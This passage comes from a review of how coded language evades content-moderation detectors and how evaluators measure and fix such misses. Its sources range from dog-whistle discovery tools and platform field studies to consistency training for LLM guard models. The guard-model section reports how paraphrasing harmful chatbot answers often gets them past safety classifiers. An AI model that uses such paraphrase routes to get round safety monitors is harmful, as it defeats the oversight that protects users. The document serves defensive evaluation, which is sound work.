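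Their program first collects every sentence containing a target word and blanks the word out. BERT, a language model they had adapted to the forum's writing, then predicts the missing word. If no target word is among its top five predictions, the program discards the sentence as too vague. It would probably discard "Why is it so hard to find ___?" because the blank could be "jobs" or "gold". For each word in BERT's vocabulary, the program adds up the probabilities of that word filling each remaining blank, then ranks the words by their totals. "Pot" should rank high because people use it the same way they use "marijuana".

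When Zhu and colleagues searched about 1.27 million Reddit posts for drug euphemisms, 45% of their top 20 candidates and 36% of their top 100 were on a US government list of drug slang. Without the step that discards vague sentences, the figure for the top 100 was 26%. These figures are probably too low, because they examined ten supposed errors and considered only five to be real. Some of the others were euphemisms missing from the list. They couldn't measure what share of the euphemisms in the posts their method found, because a word on the list might never appear there or appear only in its ordinary sense.

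The method works only if some posts in the data still use the plain word. A platform that removes every such post would have to take sentences containing the word from elsewhere. The method also handles only single words, and it produced many false matches when Zhu and colleagues tried it on racial slurs, which people in that data used interchangeably with general swearing.

Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, set a harder task. They gave a program about a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and asked it to find the rest. Older methods based on word similarity, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, did very badly. Sasse and colleagues' own system, EarShot, converts each post to a vector and, for every post with a known dog whistle, retrieves the post closest in meaning. In one version, a language model lists the dog whistles in the retrieved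 posts. In the other, a classifier or language model filters those posts, and a simpler program then extracts keywords from the ones that remain.

| Posts searched | Version | Suggestions that were correct | Hidden dog whistles found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, a dog whistle in every post | Language model lists terms | 20.3% | 56.3% |
| Gab, a far-right network | Language model lists terms | 3.0% | 13.6% |
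| Gab | Filter, then keywords | 14.8% | 1.7% |
| Twitter | Language model lists terms | 0.9% | 60.3% |
| Twitter | Filter, then keywords | 10.0% | 1.5% |

The Twitter percentages are consistent with a set of 136 hidden terms, of which the first version found 82 and the second found two. The first version's precision implies roughly 8,700 suggestions, which an expert could check in about 145 hours at a minute each. That is tedious but feasible for a platform that wants a glossary. The second version avoids most of that work but misses nearly all the terms. Its best filter on Twitter was a hate speech classifier, which will tend to discard posts disguised well enough to fool such classifiers.

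In the Twitter sample, which was meant to be the realistic case, one in seven tweets contained a string matching a known dog whistle, whether or not it was used as one. Coded terms are surely rarer in an ordinary feed, so precision there would probably be even lower. On the other hand, the test counted any suggestion outside the glossary as wrong, even if it was a real code that nobody had recorded, so it measures how well a program rediscovers known terms. The systems found no emoji, and they often missed recent terms and ambiguous phrases such as "Federal Reserve".

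Newer work tries to rely less on known terms. *IYKYK* uses social patterns and changes over time in extremist forums to find candidate words, then tests whether language models can identify and decode them. Firoozfar and colleagues put their taxonomy in the model's prompt so that it looks for ways of encoding a meaning instead of words similar to those on a known list. This could reveal a new term the first time it appears, whereas a method based on word statistics needs the term to recur. None of these methods helps much with a hint that is used only once.

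### What field studies show about frequency

A field study can show that people use coded language, but whether it can show how often depends on its sampling. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied videos harmful to teenagers on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai. They labelled 1,755 harmful videos by hand and found 13 types of jargon in at least 11.05% of them, or about 194 videos. For example, "roller skating" meant riding a bike or scooter on its back wheel.

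The 11.05% describes only the 1,755 videos collected, not harmful videos on the two platforms in general. To find them, the researchers searched for terms that recurred in harmful videos, then had simulated teenage accounts follow and like the creators they found. Recruitment of minors for exploitative purposes makes up 18.3% of this collection but only 2.8% of the harmful videos in ordinary feeds, which they measured separately. The share of jargon could differ just as much. Zhou and colleagues call 11.05% a conservative lower bound because they may have missed some codes. But their 13 types include cigarette brands and "betel nut", the ordinary name of a stimulant, so some of the videos they counted may not be disguised at all.

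Their separate feed study has a larger problem with false positives. A classifier flagged 6.11% of 168,165 videos recommended to simulated accounts. On a test set of 1,000 other videos, it wrongly flagged 4.30% of the harmless ones. At that rate, false positives would account for more than two thirds of the 6.11%. The false positive rate must have been lower on at least some feeds, because in one comparison the classifier flagged only 2.65% of Douyin videos. A published hand check of a few hundred flagged videos would help settle the true prevalence of harmful videos, which remains unclear.

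Zhou and colleagues say that disguised videos were more likely than plain ones to survive their first month, but they don't give separate survival rates for the two groups. On Kwai, 95.9% of the harmful videos found in December 2025 were still online a month later, so disguise can't have made much difference to survival there. The comparison leaves out anything the platforms blocked at upload, because every video had reached a feed before the researchers found it.

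*Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026), a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism, tracked antisemitic slang across more than 15 platforms. It collected posts containing any of about 1,000 keywords, and a language model classified roughly 305,000 of them as antisemitic. The collection excludes posts without any of the keywords, so it can't show what share of antisemitism is coded. It is better suited to tracking known words over time. For example, a slang term for junk food that began as an antisemitic conspiracy theory stayed mostly on forums through 2023, then surged on X and other large platforms in late 2025.

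Comparisons between platforms are much less certain. Benzoni kept only a fifth of the posts collected from the forum 4chan. In the reduced data, 4chan accounted for 51% of antisemitic abuse between users, and Benzoni estimates that its share before the cut was about 84%. Multiplying only 4chan's posts by five gives the same figure. But the study also cut several other large sources to a fifth, so 84% is too high if any of them contributed to the abuse.

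Benzoni also found that openly hateful slurs stayed mostly on 4chan while more deniable terms spread, and attributes the difference to deniability. That is plausible, but larger platforms may have removed the open slurs before anyone collected them.

Evasion can also be estimated by counting users instead of posts. UC Irvine (2025) describes a study of online communities in which only a small fraction of members posted openly antisemitic content, while more than a third posted implicitly antisemitic content. This suggests that veiled hostility is more widespread than open hostility, but counting users doesn't show how often each member posts such content.

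### Evidence of intent to evade

A coded word doesn't prove that its user was trying to get past a detector. Zhu and colleagues note that drug slang may just be the normal vocabulary of a drug forum, where someone who always wrote "marijuana" might be suspected of being an undercover police officer. Benzoni writes that many users of the junk-food term have little idea where it came from. Counting every use as evasion would include these people in the estimate, and flagging every use would punish them.

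VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) presents itself as a study of far-right TikTok accounts that evade moderation, but its evidence comes from comments under one *Daily Mail* video about an Elon Musk speech. The video had 131,000 comments when the researchers recorded the count. They chose it for its high engagement and sorted comments by hand, so the study can document the emoji, numbers and symbols in use but can't measure how common they are. Some commenters openly taught others how to use the codes, which may have been an attempt to fool software while welcoming people, but could also reflect a group's enjoyment of having its own language.

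Users' behavior after moderation is better evidence. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examines what users wrote after the gaming platform masked their chat messages. A user who immediately rewords a masked message has probably noticed the filter and is trying to get around it. The researchers selected the cases that were easiest to interpret, so they can't estimate the rate of evasion. The study also misses people whose first disguise worked.

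A platform could turn this design into a measurement by taking a random sample of masked messages and calculating the share that senders reword within a minute. It would also need the rewording rate for similar messages it did not mask, because people often rephrase when nobody answers. The difference between the two rates would estimate how much rewording the filter causes.

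## Correcting a detector and testing it again

Once an evaluator has found what a detector misses, the detector's operator can add terms to a list, retrain a classifier on the missed posts or rewrite a language model's instructions. The miss rate will almost certainly fall if the operator then reruns the same test, but the detector may have memorised the codes in that test rather than become better at recognising veiled meaning. In EvoHarmBench, fine-tuning on ordinary moderation data barely changed how often adaptive rewriting succeeded.

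### Holding out terms, mechanisms and months

To tell the two apart, the evaluator keeps some disguises out of the correction and saves them for the retest. In this invented example, an operator tries two fixes on a detector that missed 60% of every kind of disguised text:

| Test texts | Before | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: terms used in the fix | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| Missed: new terms, same mechanisms | 60% | 57% | 32% |
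| Missed: mechanisms left out of the fix | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| Missed: posts from the next three months | 60% | 48% | 35% |
| Flagged: harmless look-alikes | 4% | 15% | 5% |

Fix A catches more of the terms it was trained on than Fix B does, but it works as little more than a longer word list. It improves on later posts only because some old terms are still in use, and it flags far more harmless texts that contain them, such as posts by real accountants. With Fix B, 70% of the gain carries over to new terms and more than a third to evasion mechanisms it was not trained on.

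The training data must not contain a held-out term or its plurals, respellings or emoji versions. It also must not contain expressions that combine a held-out mechanism with another one. An operator can't remove anything from the data a developer used to train a language model, so the safest test uses posts written after that data's cutoff date.

Splitting the data by date also tests for changes beyond vocabulary. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how the language, sounds and images in these videos shift quickly. Korean pop imagery, for instance, was less common in them before the early 2020s. The old and new detectors should classify the same later posts, because those posts may be easier or harder to classify than the earlier ones.

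The evaluator has to redo the adaptive test from scratch, developing new rewrites against the corrected detector. Rewrites developed against the old detector are much less effective against any other, so reusing them would make almost any change look like an improvement. The evaluator should also set both versions to the same false positive rate before comparing how many harmful texts each one misses.

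### Training a detector to be consistent

A detector can learn to give the same verdict to texts with the same meaning, instead of learning more codes. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tried this in *Guarding the Meaning* on six guard models that screen a chatbot's answers. Each model scores an answer's safety from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as unsafe. One model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", 0.41.

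Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answer prompts from ToxiGen and rephrase each answer several times. They used the same model to judge which paraphrases kept the meaning, and discarded the rest. They checked this judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted were near-equivalent by the human ratings, and it accepted 57% of all the near-equivalent pairs. Its precision passes 90% only with a looser standard of equivalence, or with a confidence cut-off so strict that it accepts just 6.5% of the near-equivalent pairs.

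The filter probably did better in use than on the benchmark, because only a quarter of the benchmark pairs were near-equivalent, while most paraphrases written on request should be. The judge accepted about 27% of the near misses in the benchmark. If 80% of the paraphrases were good and the rest were near misses, about 89% of the accepted ones would be good. Some bad paraphrases still got through. For example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which lets authorised people in, so a change of verdict between the two isn't clearly an error.

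The label flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict from the original. It includes changes in both directions and rises with the number of paraphrases, so it isn't comparable with the flip rate used for evasion. Pinneri and Louizos calculate it separately for answers whose original wording scored as confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 or more), then average the three rates.

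The training needs no human labels. For each set of paraphrases, the procedure calculates a target score and adjusts a small number of added parameters to move every paraphrase's score closer to it. Suppose five versions of an answer score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90, where higher means safer. Their mean, 0.49, is well above their median, 0.30, because a minority look much safer than the rest. The target is therefore the 25th percentile, 0.25, and the model learns to rate all five as unsafe. The target is the 75th percentile if a minority look much less safe than the rest, and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric.

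Pinneri and Louizos measured accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate set of answers with human safety labels:

| Guard model | Label flip rate before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
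| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

The average label flip rate fell from 36.1% to 14.9%, and accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points. (For two models the published rate after training doesn't match its three components, which average 27.8% for the large Llama Guard and 5.3% for the large Granite. The errors nearly cancel in the overall figure.)

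Much of that drop may be unrelated to evasion. Pinneri and Louizos also tried temperature scaling, which makes a model's scores less extreme, or sometimes more extreme, without moving any across 0.5. It therefore can't change any verdict, but it still cut the average label flip rate to 21.1% because answers moved from one confidence group to another.

The useful measure of evasion is how often a model flags an answer in its original wording but passes at least one paraphrase. On average, this rate fell from 68% to 45%, a real improvement but smaller than the headline suggests. Among answers that a model first rated safe, flips became more common in five of the six models but still averaged only 2.6%.

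Even the fall from 68% to 45% is measured across different sets of answers, because training changed which originals the models flagged. For the small Llama Guard, the simplest fractions that fit the published rates are 31 of 39 answers before training and 32 of 87 afterwards. If those are the true counts, the model flagged more than twice as many originals after training, but about the same number had a paraphrase that got through. Measuring flips on a fixed set of answers that people had labelled harmful would avoid this problem.

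Pinneri and Louizos tested on styles that never appeared in training, which is harder than testing on new paraphrases in familiar styles. They had answers rewritten as Shakespeare, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. After training, label flips among answers confidently rated unsafe fell in all six models, from an average of 48% to 23%. Flips among answers confidently rated safe rose in three of the models, including from 19% to 27% in the large Granite model. Pinneri and Louizos note that the method addresses natural variation, not deliberate attacks, and that paraphrases written by people would test it better. Pirate talk also leaves most of the content explicit, unlike a euphemism or a hint.

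A detector can be consistent and still be wrong. The small ShieldGemma became the most consistent of the six, but its accuracy on BeaverTails was still no better than chance. A detector that passed everything would never change its verdict. Something close to this happened when Pinneri and Louizos used the plain mean as the target. Scores drifted upwards, some models no longer rated anything confidently unsafe, and accuracy fell by about 1%.

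Their preferred target can also reinforce a mistake. If five versions of a harmful answer score 0.10, 0.20, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the target is 0.75. The model previously caught two of the five, but training now teaches it to pass them all. Consistency training therefore needs a check against human labels on the disguised texts themselves.

### Describing mechanisms in the prompt

An operator who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. Firoozfar and colleagues tested whether their taxonomy of disguises helps language models find coded language in the 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts. Each model received the same rules and four examples, plus either no taxonomy, one of four earlier taxonomies, or the new one.

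| Model | Taxonomy in prompt | Accuracy | Coded posts missed | Uncoded posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 78.5% | 39.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | New | 84.3% | 22.8% | 10.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None | 82.2% | 28.1% | 9.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | New | 83.2% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | None | 79.8% | 33.1% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | New | 82.8% | 26.6% | 9.7% |

The new taxonomy raised accuracy over the best earlier taxonomy for each model, by 3.8 points for GPT-5.4, 0.9 for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.1 for DeepSeek V4. Only DeepSeek missed fewer coded posts without flagging more uncoded ones. GPT-5.4 also found 62.3% of the individual coded expressions, up from 48.3%, but the share of its suggestions that were correct fell from 79.1% to 70.7%.

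That trade would look worse on a live platform. Nearly half of the test posts were coded. If only 1% of 100,000 posts were coded, GPT-5.4 with the new prompt would catch about 170 more of them but wrongly flag about 3,300 more uncoded posts. The actual number of wrong flags would probably be lower, because many of the uncoded test posts came from searches for coded terms and so resemble coded posts more than ordinary posts do.

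An incomplete taxonomy could be worse than none. Two of the earlier taxonomies lowered the accuracy of all three models; GPT-5.4's fell from 78.5% to about 77%. Firoozfar and colleagues attribute this to gaps in coverage, which is plausible if a model treats a partial list as complete.

They also removed one class at a time from the new taxonomy, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.9 points. This comes close to holding out a mechanism, but they report only overall accuracy, not how many posts of the missing class the model still caught. Gaps in coverage can't fully explain the drops. Only 10 of the 2,000 posts contained a cross-linguistic disguise, so missing all of them would lower accuracy by half a point, but removing that class lowered it by 2.4 points. The shorter prompt must have changed decisions on unrelated posts.

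A test on 800 Chinese customer reviews is better evidence of a real gain, because other researchers had collected and labelled the reviews and nobody adapted the taxonomy to Chinese. With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 caught 41.6% of the coded reviews, compared with 17.1% without it, while its false positive rate rose only from 2.2% to 2.7%. Firoozfar and colleagues say samples from different periods are still needed.

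All of these figures measure detection of coded language, not detection of harm. Firoozfar and colleagues suggest using the taxonomy for early screening and having other models or people judge intent and harm.

### Harmless uses of coded language

*Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok* (Grant-Allen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 188 videos from ten popular hashtags, some of them coded or misspelled. People used the hashtags to encourage recovery and to mourn relatives, but also to joke about self-harm or glamorise it. One creator wrote "unalive" in a video meant to discourage self-harm. TikTok permits recovery stories and prevention messages, so a detector that flagged every use of the word would remove posts that the policy allows. The study doesn't count the videos in each category, so we can't tell from it how often those flags would be wrong.

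People also disguise words when they discuss other sensitive subjects. Participants in *Perspectives of Young People on Social Media-Based Sexuality Education* reported that feminist sex educators in China replace sensitive words with symbols or sound-alikes to avoid censorship. In the personal blog post *Sex, Censorship, and the Algorithim*, cutpriceguignol (2025) complains that people now write "grape" for "rape" and that such vagueness makes it harder to discuss risks. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, which covers advice on reducing the dangers of drug use, describes coded language as a way for people to resist moderation they consider unjust. However, people who need the advice may not find or understand it when it is coded.

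An overall false positive rate can hide this kind of over-flagging. Suppose a coded term appears in 10,000 posts, of which 500 are harmful. A detector that flags them all is wrong on 95% of them, but the 9,500 mistakes add less than one percentage point to its false positive rate over a million harmless posts. The evaluator therefore needs a separate sample of harmless uses of each common code, labeled by people who know the community.

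A detector can deter people from making acceptable content. The false positive rate doesn't measure this harm, because content that was never made can't appear in a test sample. *The Triumph of Substance* found that sex education videos on Douyin concentrate on medical topics and avoid subjects such as sexual minorities. It attributes this partly to keyword-sensitive moderation and partly to social norms and user reports.

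### The case for and against stricter detection

Supporters of stricter detection can point to harmful posts that stay up. Martínez-Pastor, Blanco-Ruiz and Feijóo (2025), in *Digital mental health and hidden support*, studied 400 TikTok posts about self-harm, many of them in coded language. None carried a TikTok warning, and explicit discouragement of self-harm was rare. TikTok had recommended about three quarters of the posts to a simulated account, so it was promoting such material as well as failing to remove it. The study also found that 97.5% of the accounts were still active, but this is much weaker evidence because the sample excluded deleted and suspended posts.

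The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) makes a similar case about hate speech. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined two posts that used a monkey emoji to demean Black people. Meta's classifiers had selected both posts for checking but taken no action. The Board told Meta to audit its training data and keep adding examples of new hateful uses of emoji to it, in all languages.

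The same emoji also appears in posts that condemn racism, and in jokes that Black users seem to make about themselves. Meta told the Board that its classifiers remove only explicit violations, to limit wrongful removals. Grant-Allen and colleagues favour better moderation of coded terms, but acknowledge that users may see it as censorship, lose trust in suicide prevention or move to less regulated sites.

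Another argument against stricter detection is that moderation itself leads users to replace banned terms with coded ones. *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* points out that censoring common mental health terms can turn the codes into the normal vocabulary, which leaves the platform with the same problem as before.

This argument is strongest against rules that penalise a word whatever it means. If people could write "suicide" in a post about grief without penalty, fewer of them would need a code, and the remaining coded posts would be more suspicious. The argument is weaker against detectors that judge meaning, because someone promoting self-harm has a reason to disguise the message under any rule that forbids it. People can also keep using a code after the rule that produced it no longer applies, as some do when they say "unalive"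 aloud. A platform could measure the effect by lifting the penalty on a plain word in randomly chosen communities and comparing their use of the code with that of other communities several months later.

### Context, account history and human review

More evidence can reduce both kinds of error. In *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, an eating disorder specialist describes an account devoted to videos of its owner's severely underweight body. TikTok left it up because the captions never mentioned eating disorders, although commenters were asking for diet tips. A detector given the comments might have flagged the account. But hostile users could then get an innocent post removed by filling its replies with coded terms. The evaluator should run the detector with and without the surrounding text and count both the errors the context corrects and those it introduces.

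Account history can help a detector judge posts containing a term that is usually harmless. Suppose 10% of the posts containing the term are harmful, and harmful posts are nine times as likely as harmless ones to come from an account with a confirmed violation. Half of the posts containing the term from those accounts would then be harmful. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a submission from CyberWell, which campaigns against online antisemitism, criticizes inconsistent enforcement against large accounts that repeatedly spread hate. Past violations are useful evidence only if they were real. If a detector has wrongly flagged someone's harmless slang before, using that record would make it more likely to wrongly flag them again.

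Human reviewers can also miss coded posts. In both of the Oversight Board's emoji cases, they left the post up on appeal. A routing fault had also sent the Brazilian post to someone who didn't know Portuguese. An evaluator should therefore test the detector and the reviewers together, using known coded posts and harmless look-alikes.

Meta now uses language models for a second opinion, mainly on posts that its systems have already flagged for removal. This can prevent wrongful removals but can't catch a disguised post that the first classifier missed. In the statement *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues call for regular audits of actual performance and for Meta to publish its test results. An audit that included a random sample of unflagged posts would show how many disguised ones never reach the second model.
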